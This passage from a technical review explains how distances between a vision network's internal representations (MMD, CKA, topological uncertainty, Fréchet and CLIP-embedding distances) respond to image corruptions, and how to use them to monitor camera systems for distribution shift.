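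*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) also sets its threshold from past distances between samples of the same distribution, at a significance level such as 0.05, and updates it as new data arrive. But it compares each short stretch of the stream with the one before, so it is better suited to a sudden change, such as a cracked lens, than to a slow drift of focus.

### Why MMD rises with noise in one space but not in another

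MMD's response can be proved monotone in one case, when noise is added directly to the points that the kernel compares. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean points and $P_\sigma$ the distribution after adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The kernel must be translation-invariant, meaning that $k(a,b)$ depends only on $a-b$, as in the Gaussian kernel.

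By a theorem of Bochner, every continuous kernel of this type is a mixture of waves with weights $\Lambda(\omega)$ that are never negative. MMD then becomes a weighted comparison of the characteristic functions $\psi(\omega) = \mathbb{E}[e^{i\omega\cdot r}]$, which describe a distribution by its average against each wave:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \int \lvert\psi_P(\omega) - \psi_Q(\omega)\rvert^2\, d\Lambda(\omega).$$

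The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, and that of the noise is $e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}$. So $\psi_{P_\sigma}(\omega) = \psi_P(\omega)\,e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}$, and

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,P_\sigma) = \int \lvert\psi_P(\omega)\rvert^2\left(1 - e^{-\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2/2}\right)^2 d\Lambda(\omega).$$

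The bracket rises with $\sigma$ for every wave except the constant one, where it stays at zero. The integral therefore cannot fall as $\sigma$ grows, and neither can MMD, whatever the clean distribution. The Fréchet distance cannot fall either, because the noise does not change the means and adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance in every direction.

The guarantee applies to the true distributions, not to estimates from small windows. Suppose the clean points are single numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and $h = 1$. MMD² is then 0.0025 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.025 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.12 for $\sigma = 2$. Under the first formula, a window of 200 clean values would have an MMD² of about 0.002 by chance, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ would be hard to detect.

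Camera noise enters at the pixels, and a network then processes the result. Clipping already breaks the assumption of independent noise. The network breaks it more thoroughly. Three ReLUs can form a unit that responds only to inputs between −1 and 1:

$$g(x) = \max(x+1,0) - 2\max(x,0) + \max(x-1,0).$$

If $x = 2$ for every clean picture, $g$ is always 0. With noise of $\sigma = 2$ on $x$, about 24% of the pictures fall in the active range. The share drops to 15% with $\sigma = 5$ and 4% with $\sigma = 20$, because the larger noise moves most values above or below the range. The MMD between the clean and noisy values of $g$ therefore rises and then falls back towards zero, even though the noise on $x$ keeps growing. An engineer can still use the guarantee to check the monitor's software. If MMD clearly falls as the engineer adds more noise to stored representations, there is a bug or the sample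 is too small.

### Two models or two layers on the same pictures

CKA and RTD need paired representations, but an operator can get these without clean copies by running two different classifiers on the same incoming pictures. Each picture then has a matching row in both models' tables of representations. The operator can compute the CKA between the two models on today's window and compare it with the values from normal windows.

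In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) studied how the similarity between two models changes with the data. It changed on data from outside the training distribution, which is what a monitor needs. It also changed on data that represented only part of the training set, such as a single class, so a monitor might raise an alarm on a morning when only lorries appear. The ranking of models by similarity changed little across reasonable datasets. If model A was more similar to model B than model C was, that usually held on other datasets too. Brown and colleagues consider this good news for researchers who compare models, but it is also a reason to monitor the size of the similarity rather than the ranking.

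A single score for the whole window can hide a few badly affected pictures. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, give each picture its own score. Let $K(Y)_i$ be the list of inner products between picture $i$ and all the pictures in the first model, and $K(Z)_i$ the same list in the second. Their measure, Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment (PNKA), is the cosine between the two lists:

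$$\text{PNKA}(i) = \frac{K(Y)_i^\top K(Z)_i}{\lVert K(Y)_i\rVert\,\lVert K(Z)_i\rVert}.$$

An image's similarity score is high if two models place the image near the same neighbours. Two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an overall CKA of 0.925 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but about 710 individual images scored below 0.85. The models disagreed more often about these low-scoring images and misclassified more of them.

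Kolling and colleagues then altered 10% of the test images, for example by blurring them, and left the rest clean. The blurred images tended to score lower, and the pattern held for other networks, for CIFAR-100 and for other proportions of altered images. The comparison pools blur widths from 0.5 to 2.5 pixels, so it does not show whether the score keeps falling as the blur grows. In a live system, by contrast, a defocused lens blurs every picture in the window and leaves no clean neighbours. The operator could get around this by scoring each new picture against the stored reference pictures, which both models have already processed, but that variant needs its own test.

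Running a second model takes extra computing time, and an operator who runs one can just count how often the two models' predictions differ. Comparing two layers of one model removes the need for a second model. Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, tried this on networks that estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps. The maps came from CAMELS, a collection of cosmological simulations made with different physical models, including IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. The team measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

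| Maps | Trained on | Tested on | R², amount of matter | R², clumpiness of matter | CKA between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature | IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | lower |
| Gas temperature | IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 0.16 | −10.61 | much higher |
| Matter density | SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.99 | 0.98 | about the same as below |
| Matter density | SIMBA | IllustrisTNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | about the same as above |

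The CKA similarity between the network's layers was higher than usual when the network failed on the new maps, as if the later layers hardly changed their input, but it looked normal when the network still worked. If this held generally, CKA could separate harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels. Each comparison used 50 maps, and the results were the same with other numbers of at least 16 to 32, so a daily window would be large enough.

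But these are only two cases. Gondhalekar and colleagues note that the matter maps seem to differ less between the simulations than the temperature maps do, so CKA may have tracked the size of the shift rather than the harm. CKA also gives outliers so much weight that a few extreme maps could raise it between all layers. In any case, a monitor of this type should raise an alarm when similarity rises as well as when it falls.

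### Topological Uncertainty and deep graph persistence

*Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) compares a single image with averages stored from the training data, so it needs neither a clean copy nor a window of images. For two neighbouring layers, it builds an activation graph in which the link from unit $i$ to unit $j$ has weight $\lvert W_{ij}x_i\rvert$, where $W_{ij}$ is the network's weight and $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ for that image. The graph shows which connections are strongly active for that image.

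The program then finds the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the largest total weight that connects all units without forming a loop, and sorts its weights. Suppose two units have activations 2 and 1. The first has weights 1 and −3 to the two units of the next layer, and the second has weights 4 and 0.5. The four links have weights 2, 6, 4 and 0.5, and the tree keeps 6, 4 and 2. If the average sorted list for training pictures with the same predicted class is 5, 4 and 1, the distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two lists, $\sqrt{(1+0+1)/3} = 0.82$. Topological Uncertainty is the average of this distance over the layers.

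At the depot, comparing within the predicted class should keep the score from rising merely because bicycles become rare in winter. But sorting the weights discards which link each one belongs to, so two quite different patterns of activity can have the same score.

Lacombe and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They then took 1,000 test images and inverted up to 500 randomly chosen pixels in each, swapping black and white. As more pixels were inverted, accuracy dropped sharply and Topological Uncertainty rose. The network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class, stayed very close to 1, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the problem. Under Gaussian blur, Topological Uncertainty also rose, but confidence tracked the loss of accuracy well. Even in this small experiment, the advantage of looking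 inside the network over monitoring its confidence depended on the type of corruption.

Topological Uncertainty also varied in how well it separated CIFAR-10 pictures from foreign ones. The chance that a foreign picture scored higher than a CIFAR-10 picture was 88% for images of pure Gaussian noise but only 57% for photographs of textures, where guessing gives 50%. Speed may also be an obstacle, since building the graph for a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs took up to 0.9 seconds on a laptop processor. Lacombe and colleagues expect better software to reduce this time.

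Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, argue that treating each layer separately ignores how the layers work together. They instead trace paths from the input pixels to the output classes. Each path is as strong as its weakest connection, and the strongest path between a pixel and a class gives the weight for that pair. They first standardise each layer so that one with unusually large values does not dominate, then build a single spanning tree from the pixel-class weights.

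They tested both methods as window monitors. For each picture, the program computes the distance to the average of every class, which gives ten numbers on CIFAR-10. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the window with an equally large set of clean pictures, one number at a time, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10, a correction for running ten tests at once. The corruptions had six strengths, and in some windows only 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures were corrupted. Averaged over all of these, the detection rates on CIFAR-10 were:

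| Pictures in window | Method | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise | Pixel dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Topological Uncertainty | 1.3% | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 10 | Deep graph persistence | 1.2% | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| 50 | Topological Uncertainty | 4.1% | 20.1% | 44.1% |
| 50 | Deep graph persistence | 4.6% | 36.3% | 60.5% |
| 200 | Topological Uncertainty | 15.9% | 42.9% | 71.1% |
| 200 | Deep graph persistence | 19.7% | 64.4% | 89.4% |

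Pixel dropout, which turns random pixels black, is the easiest to detect, and blur is by far the hardest. With windows of 10 pictures, the detection rate for blur is hardly above the false alarm rate of about 1%. With 200 pictures, the method still misses four out of five blurred windows, even though the images are only 32 pixels wide and the blur widths run from 1 to 6 pixels (cut off at the edges of a small filter). A simpler method that uses the whole activation graph of the last layer detected 27.6% of these windows.

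The comparison also depends on the dataset. On MNIST with 200 pictures, deep graph persistence detected 91% of the noisy windows, against 51% for Topological Uncertainty, but did slightly worse on pixel dropout (72% against 76%). Girrbach and colleagues also report that deep graph persistence is weaker than the other methods at detecting rotation and zoom. All the networks tested were fully connected, without the sliding filters of modern image classifiers. False alarm rates stayed below 2.3%, under the permitted 5%, so a threshold set on held-out windows could probably detect more shifts without exceeding that limit.

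Mixed windows are harder to detect for a reason that MMD makes exact. If a share $\delta$ of the window comes from a shifted distribution $Q$ and the rest from the normal distribution $P$, the averages mix in the same proportion, and

$$\text{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-\delta)P + \delta Q\big) = \delta\,\text{MMD}(P,Q).$$

A defocused lens affects every picture, but a headlight shining into the camera might affect only one in four. With a quarter of the pictures corrupted, MMD² is a sixteenth of what it would be if all of them were. The chance fluctuations of MMD² shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures in the window, so the window must be about 16 times as large to detect the shift equally well.

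### Window size, network and delay

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* also reports that larger windows helped with natural shifts. Its monitors tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 pictures. The study trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and used them on two others with matching classes. On the harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, from 98.4% to 88.2% for ResNet-50, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for ViT-B/16.

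Detection generally improved with window size, but much more for some tests than for others. With ResNet-18 on the harder collection, the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a consistently high detection rate even with windows of 16 pictures. A test based on the Hellinger distance between histograms detected few shifts in small windows but more in larger ones. A detector's performance could also change with the network or the collection, so an operator cannot assume that a window size chosen for another system will work. A high detection rate at 16 pictures is useful only if the false alarm rate at that window size is also low.

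Detectors that score single pictures did much worse. The best of six had a 77% chance of giving a shifted picture a higher score than an unshifted one. To catch 95% of the shifted pictures, it would have had to flag 85% of the unshifted ones. A window does better because it averages scores from several pictures. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, 77% corresponds to means about 1.06 standard deviations apart. The average of 16 independent scores varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the means for shifted and unshifted windows are about 4.2 of the average's standard deviations apart, and the two distributions overlap little.

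A larger window takes longer to fill, and a detector takes time to process it. The study measured only the processing time, which depended on the software as much as on the statistical test. The same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in one library than in another, and the MMD implementation, which ran on a GPU, was faster than tests that ran on a CPU. The single-image detectors took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image.

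How much computation time matters depends on the application. A depot that receives 200 vehicles a day needs about a third of a day to fill a window of 64, so a few seconds of computation make no difference. A drone that films 30 frames a second fills the same window in about two seconds and may have to react within milliseconds. But its 64 frames show nearly the same piece of ground, so they carry far less information than 64 independent images. The study's shifts also combine different places, cameras and seasons, as stated in the paper, so the detection rates do not show how well these tests would detect blur alone.

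### Repeated tests

A monitor that tests every day will eventually raise a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the operator would have to test each day at a level of $0.05/365$, or 1 in 7,300. A permutation test would then need at least 7,299 shuffles, which is feasible. Setting the threshold at the largest distance among held-out normal windows would require 7,299 windows, or 20 years of daily data. The stricter level would also delay the detection of a weak shift.

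Adding up small excesses over time works better for a lens that drifts slowly. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control, does this. Lamaakal and colleagues list it among the classical tests for data streams, and Dolin and colleagues cite its use for tracking the inputs of medical AI. Let $z_t$ be the distance on day $t$, minus its normal average and divided by its normal standard deviation. The chart keeps a running total

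$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 5, for example. On normal days the total keeps falling back to zero. If a shift raises the average distance by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 a day.

For independent, normally distributed values, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 930 days and detects such a shift after about 10 days on average. An alarm on any single day above three standard deviations is false about once in 740 days, but takes 44 days on average to detect the same shift. The chart loses its advantage if normal days resemble their neighbours, because small deviations over a week of fog would also accumulate and could raise a false alarm. Overlapping windows cause the same problem, so the operator should use windows that share no pictures.

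A company with cameras at 200 depots runs many monitors at once and can hardly avoid all false alarms. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods for this situation that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If the company keeps this rate at 10%, technicians should find a real change in the pictures on about nine in ten visits, though not necessarily a faulty lens.

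## How the response differs across networks, layers and measures

ResNet-20 is far smaller than most networks now in use. In larger networks, representations also tend to move further as noise and blur increase, but the size of the movement varies widely. Some measures level off early, and a few fall even as the images get worse.

### Cluster counts in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and passes them through layers that exchange information between patches. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) adapted one called ViT-B/16 to CIFAR-10 and studied its representations of 200 test pictures, 20 from each class. The network's 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. Their program links two pictures if their cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between their representations) is below a threshold, then counts the resulting clusters.

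It also computes two kinds of purity. Overall purity is the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Per-class purity is the share of a class that lies in its largest cluster, averaged over the ten classes. At layer 11, with pictures from CIFAR-10-C and averages over three samples, overall purity stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 in every case. The other results were:

| Corruption | Quantity | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
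|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Accuracy | 95.8% | 88.7% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| | Clusters | 33 | 58 | 83 | 128 |
| | Per-class purity | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur | Accuracy | 95.8% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| | Clusters | 33 | 34 | 76 | 94 |
| | Per-class purity | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Fog | Accuracy | 95.8% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| | Clusters | 33 | 30 | 34 | 94 |
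| | Per-class purity | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression | Accuracy | 95.8% | 89.2% | 85.2% | 80.0% |
| | Clusters | 33 | 57 | 77 | 89 |
| | Per-class purity | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The number of clusters rises with each increase in severity for noise, motion blur and JPEG compression. Mild fog lowers it from 33 to 30 and slightly raises per-class purity, but accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. The cluster count more clearly fails to reflect the loss of accuracy for fog at severity 3, where accuracy has dropped by 3.6 points and the count is still only 34.

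Small differences in the count mean little. In a similar count on ten samples of clean pictures, Athreya and Rosen found between 18 and 52 clusters. An alarm set just above 52 would go off at the average count for mild noise, but would miss motion blur at severity 1 and fog at severity 3. The count also grew with the number of clean pictures, from 23 for 250 pictures to 138 for 500 and 464 for 2,000, so the window and the reference set must be the same size.

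Overall purity is not a useful distance because it barely changes under noise, going from 0.96 to 0.96, 0.93 and 0.95, and would reach 1 if every picture formed its own cluster. Per-class purity follows accuracy much better, and Athreya and Rosen call it an accuracy-free indicator of damage. But computing it requires the correct class of every picture, and with those labels, one can count the errors directly.

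Counting clusters needs neither labels nor clean copies, but HOLE uses labels to choose the threshold at which it counts. An operator without labels would need another rule, such as placing the threshold in the largest gap between successive merging distances. Athreya and Rosen mention this option but do not test it.

The same noise can affect two networks differently. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 96.0% to 91.5%, and that of a ResNet-50 adapted to the same dataset from 89.5% to 63.0%. Under Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, ViT-B/16 still reached 89.5%, but ResNet-50 fell to 10.0%, which is chance level. An alarm threshold set for one network is therefore unlikely to suit another.

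Even for one network, noise with the same $\sigma$ can lead to different accuracies. The transformer's accuracy was 91.5% with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, but 68.3% with the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C, which has the same $\sigma$. This is probably because the benchmark adds noise to images of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging them to the transformer's 224 by 224 turns each noisy pixel into a blotch seven pixels wide, which is harder to average out than fine grain.

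### CLIP embeddings beside accuracy

OpenAI trained the CLIP network on 400 million captioned pictures. Many systems reuse its representations, usually called embeddings, and add a small classifier. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, studied three such classifiers on top of one CLIP network. Each scores a picture for a list of concepts that people can inspect, then computes the class from those scores. DCBM takes its concepts from crops of training pictures, and Label-free CBM takes them from words.

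The team computed the cosine similarity between the network's embeddings of the clean and corrupted versions of each picture. On clean pictures, DCBM is 69.8% accurate on ImageNet and 94.8% on CIFAR-10, and Label-free CBM is 75.5% accurate on ImageNet and 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

| Pictures and corruption | Quantity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | Cosine similarity | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
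| | DCBM accuracy | 54% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| | Label-free CBM accuracy | 62% | 54% | 40% | 23% | 9% |
| ImageNet, motion blur | Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| | DCBM accuracy | 57% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 14% |
| | Label-free CBM accuracy | 65% | 58% | 44% | 28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | Cosine similarity | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | DCBM accuracy | 81% | 67% | 54% | 46% | 40% |
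| | Label-free CBM accuracy | 82% | 67% | 53% | 46% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| | DCBM accuracy | 91% | 86% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| | Label-free CBM accuracy | 91% | 86% | 80% | 80% | 73% |

The similarity never rises as severity increases. It stays the same only between levels 3 and 4 of motion blur on CIFAR-10, which is probably correct because the images at those two levels are also at the same pixel distance from the originals.

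Noise on CIFAR-10 is harder to monitor this way. The first level lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.88, but the next four lower it only to 0.82, while DCBM's accuracy falls from 81% to 40%. Because the distance levels off where most of the accuracy is lost, it would give an early warning but would be a poor measure of how far accuracy has fallen.

The same similarity can also correspond to different losses in accuracy. On ImageNet, at a similarity of 0.78, DCBM's accuracy is 34% under motion blur, 45% when random pixels are missing and 46% when small patches cover parts of the image. The gap is wider across datasets. Under Gaussian noise, at a similarity of 0.82, DCBM has lost about 25 points on ImageNet and 55 on CIFAR-10.

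Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the direction of the embedding, since the similarity stays at 0.59 or above on ImageNet. This conclusion may be too strong, because CLIP embeddings of two unrelated photographs usually have a similarity well above 0, and one can't tell whether 0.59 is high without knowing that baseline.

Other measurements suggest that the type of change and the network both matter. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025), noise moved CLIP's embeddings differently from all the other changes, blur also had a large effect, and brightness and contrast changes had little. DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels, seems less sensitive to blur. *Align & Invert* (2025) found, on 100 ImageNet pictures, that DINOv2's representations of image patches stayed close to those of the originals even when blur or a loss of resolution had visibly ruined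 the picture. A monitor built on DINOv2 could therefore react late to a defocused lens.

CLIP networks can also respond differently from one another. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also cites Bao and colleagues, who found that the variance of CLIP embeddings, both within and between classes, shrinks as corruption becomes more severe. If embeddings move closer together in this way, a fixed distance threshold links more pictures, and the number of clusters could fall, whereas it rose in HOLE.

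### Fréchet distances that fall as distortion grows

The Fréchet distance has long been used to measure image quality. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using representations from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. To check the measure, they applied increasing noise and blur, among other changes, to photographs of celebrities' faces, and FID rose.

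Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, accept that FID rises with plain noise and blur but found a distortion that can lower it. They encoded generated pictures as grids of tokens, replaced some tokens at random and decoded the grids. With a replacement probability of 0.2, the pictures were visibly worse, yet FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02. FID also fell over the first few levels of distortion when they distorted real photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

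Their alternative, MMD on CLIP embeddings, rose from 0.721 to 1.190 for the generated pictures and kept rising with stronger distortion. It also rose with blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. Because it changes both the distance and the network, the comparison does not show which change explains the different result. Another of their tests suggests it was the network. Human raters preferred one generator's pictures to those of a weakened copy in 92.5% of comparisons, but FID ranked the two generators in the opposite order, as did the Kernel Inception Distance, a version of MMD computed on Inception representations.

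A distance can fall under added noise even when its formula is sound. The earlier proof that the Fréchet distance and MMD cannot fall assumes that the window starts with the same distribution as the reference set. Suppose that one activation has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set but 0.8 on a quiet morning, with the same mean. The Fréchet distance is then 0.2 before any noise is added. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 raises the window's standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, and the distance drops to 0. It returns to 0.2 only when the noise's standard deviation reaches about 0.9. If the activations follow normal distributions, MMD falls to 0 at the same point as the Fréchet distance.

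The response also depends on the reference set. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran an image generator for 15 to 50 steps and computed FID against six image collections. More steps generally improved the pictures. They lowered FID for two collections of faces but raised it for ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, whose pictures vary much more. How tightly a collection's representations cluster explained 71% of the differences in the slope of FID against steps, and 83% when DINOv2 replaced Inception. The effect remained when MMD replaced the Fréchet distance.

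The evidence is limited because it covers only six datasets, and improving generated images is not the reverse of blurring images. Still, the 2017 check used faces, the kind of dataset on which FID works best. Images from a depot camera with a fixed view and four kinds of vehicle probably resemble the face dataset more than they resemble COCO, so FID may work well on them too.

Sample size, resizing and compression can also distort the comparison. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 pictures for a reliable FID, while MMD on CLIP embeddings gave consistent values with far fewer. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that the resizing method and JPEG settings affect FID, and that in extreme cases FID improves when the pictures are degraded further. An operator should therefore resize and compress the reference pictures exactly as the live system does.

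### The choice of layer

HOLE's cluster count works only in the last layers. On clean pictures, Athreya and Rosen counted 199 clusters among 200 pictures at layer 0, 159 at layer 9, 52 at layer 10 and 33 at layer 11. At an early layer, nearly every picture is its own cluster before any corruption, so corruption can hardly raise the count.

An early layer can still suit other measures, such as shifts of mean and variance, which Schneider and colleagues found in both early and late layers. Late layers follow more processing that can discard changes irrelevant to the class, so a response there is more likely to affect the prediction.

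A late layer can also magnify a change. In the concept bottleneck models, the concept scores come directly after the CLIP embedding. At severity 5 on ImageNet, averaged over ten corruptions, the embeddings had a similarity of 0.72, but DCBM's top concept changed in 91% of the pictures. DCBM divides each concept's score by the score's spread on clean pictures, and that spread can be tiny. In one picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered a concept's score by 0.00008. The spread was 0.00003, so the rescaled score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its prediction to an egret.

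Such a sensitive measure is prone to false alarms and soon reaches its limit. On CIFAR-10, mild fog changed DCBM's top concept in 43% of images without any loss of accuracy. Gaussian noise changed it in 92% at severity 1, so the measure could rise little further at higher severities.

Zhang and colleagues note that a monitor of the concept scores' overall magnitude or entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, would not detect that the concept layer had been scrambled. DCBM's scores add up to 1 before rescaling, and even at severity 5 their magnitude changed by less than 0.1% and their entropy by less than 0.001. The rankings of the scores do change, but the team measured this against each picture's clean copy and left a live version of the measurement to future work.

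For DCBM on ImageNet, the most fragile concepts moved two to three times as far as most others, and they tended to come from small, thin crops. Retraining the classifier on the most stable 59% of concepts raised accuracy at severity 3 by 1.3 points. To monitor shift, an operator might instead track the fragile concepts, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Compressing a network can also shift its late layers. When Athreya and Rosen stored the transformer's weights as 8-bit integers, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%, but the average share of a class in its largest cluster dropped by 0.10 at layer 10, to 0.61, and by 0.05 at layer 11, to 0.80. An operator should recompute the reference representations after compressing a model, or the compression may trigger an alarm.

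### How training augmentation reduces the response

Engineers often train a network on randomly altered copies of its pictures, a technique called data augmentation. A linear network shows how this reduces the response. Suppose that the representation is $Wx$, that training pushes it towards a target $t$, and that each pixel receives Gaussian noise $\sigma\varepsilon$. The average squared error is

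$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(x + \sigma\varepsilon) - t\rVert^2 = \lVert Wx - t\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The last term is also the average squared distance that the noise moves the representation. Training reduces the total error, so it makes the network less sensitive to noise, as far as the fit to the targets allows.

Deep networks are not linear, but training with other alterations puts the same pressure on them. Colour jitter randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and random grayscale removes the colour from some of the copies. Training a network to give all these copies the same label encourages it to ignore colour. Contrastive training, which needs no labels, does this more directly, because its error falls as the representations of two altered copies of one picture become more similar. *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution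 Shifts and Corruptions?* (Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Ericsson and colleagues, who found that contrastive networks become less sensitive to the alterations used in training and, to some extent, to similar changes in real pictures.

The alteration in training need not be the same as the corruption in use. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, described each alteration $t$ by the average movement it causes in a network's last hidden layer,

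$$f(t) = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[r(t(x)) - r(x)\big],$$

where $r(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$. They then measured the distance from a corruption's average $f$ to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations on CIFAR-10, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The Spearman correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, although it was low for brightness.

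Geometric augmentations helped against motion blur, probably because overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like blur, but colour augmentations did not help. A few training examples similar to a corruption can be enough to keep error on it low. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

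These experiments measure errors rather than the distance between clean and corrupted representations. But if a network classifies noisy pictures correctly because it has learned to be insensitive to noise, its late-layer representations should also change less. That is harmless when the monitor uses the classifier's own layers, because the classifier is insensitive to the same change, but it is a problem when the monitor uses a separate network. If that network is insensitive to colour and the classifier relies on colour, a failing colour sensor could badly degrade the predictions while the measured distance barely changes.

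The results of Chhipa and colleagues suggest that the effect is less tidy than the theory. They tested six ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, with methods whose usual recipes include colour jitter, random grayscale and blur. Below are their errors on ImageNet-C beside those of an ordinary ResNet-50, on a scale where 100 is AlexNet's error:

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Six networks trained without labels |
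|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 71–76 |
| Gaussian blur | 74 | 70–77 |
| Saturation | 58 | 44–50 |
| Brightness | 57 | 41–50 |
| Contrast | 71 | 73–88 |

The gains on saturation and brightness fit the theory. But colour jitter also varies contrast, and on contrast all six networks did worse than the ordinary one. They showed no clear gain on blur either. The networks differ in more than their augmentations, so the table cannot isolate the cause. Even so, an operator should test a network's response rather than infer it from how the network was trained.

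### Few measurements for hue and grayscale

There are far fewer results for colour changes than for noise and blur. Neither HOLE nor the concept bottleneck study includes grayscale or hue. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) applies grayscale, colour shift and saturation at 20 levels each, but it tests measures of how similar two images look. Apart from the ResNet-20 experiment, there seem to be no published curves plotting a monitor's distance against the strength of a hue or grayscale change.

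The closest result is from the saturation test of Chhipa and colleagues, where the networks made more errors at severity 2 than at severity 3. This is expected, because the benchmark removes nearly all the colour at severity 2 and strengthens it at severity 3. Nearly gray pictures therefore seem harder for these networks than pictures with somewhat exaggerated colours, even though their training probably included gray ones. An engineer can measure how the distance responds to such changes in a particular network, without any labels, by fading stored pictures to gray in steps, rotating their hue up to 180 degrees and plotting the distance.

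### Roads in two countries, cats in two poses

Natural shifts do not come with a strength setting, and some of them hardly move the representation. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested this with ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network, both trained on ImageNet. They took the activations just before the classification layer and divided them by their sum, so that each picture $x$ gives a list of shares $P_x(k)$, one for each activation $k$. Averaging 100 reference pictures in the same way gives a typical pattern $Q(k)$. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

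$$D(P_x \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_k P_x(k)\,\log\frac{P_x(k)}{Q(k)},$$

which is 0 if the two patterns are identical. The method needs no paired pictures.

With Indian roads as the reference, pictures of Turkish roads had consistently higher distances than other pictures of Indian roads. But with sleeping cats as the reference, standing cats and other sleeping cats had almost the same distances. Ponde and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training does not require a network to separate poses, whereas the roads differ in vegetation, vehicles, markings and buildings. If the road pictures come from separate collections, they may also differ in camera or compression, which would make them easier to tell apart.

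Ignoring pose helps an ImageNet classifier, because the correct label is the same whether a cat is standing or sleeping. But if a veterinary clinic used the same activations to monitor a camera that checks whether animals are standing, a change from mostly standing to mostly sleeping cats could go undetected.

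## Internal distances compared with signals from the model's outputs

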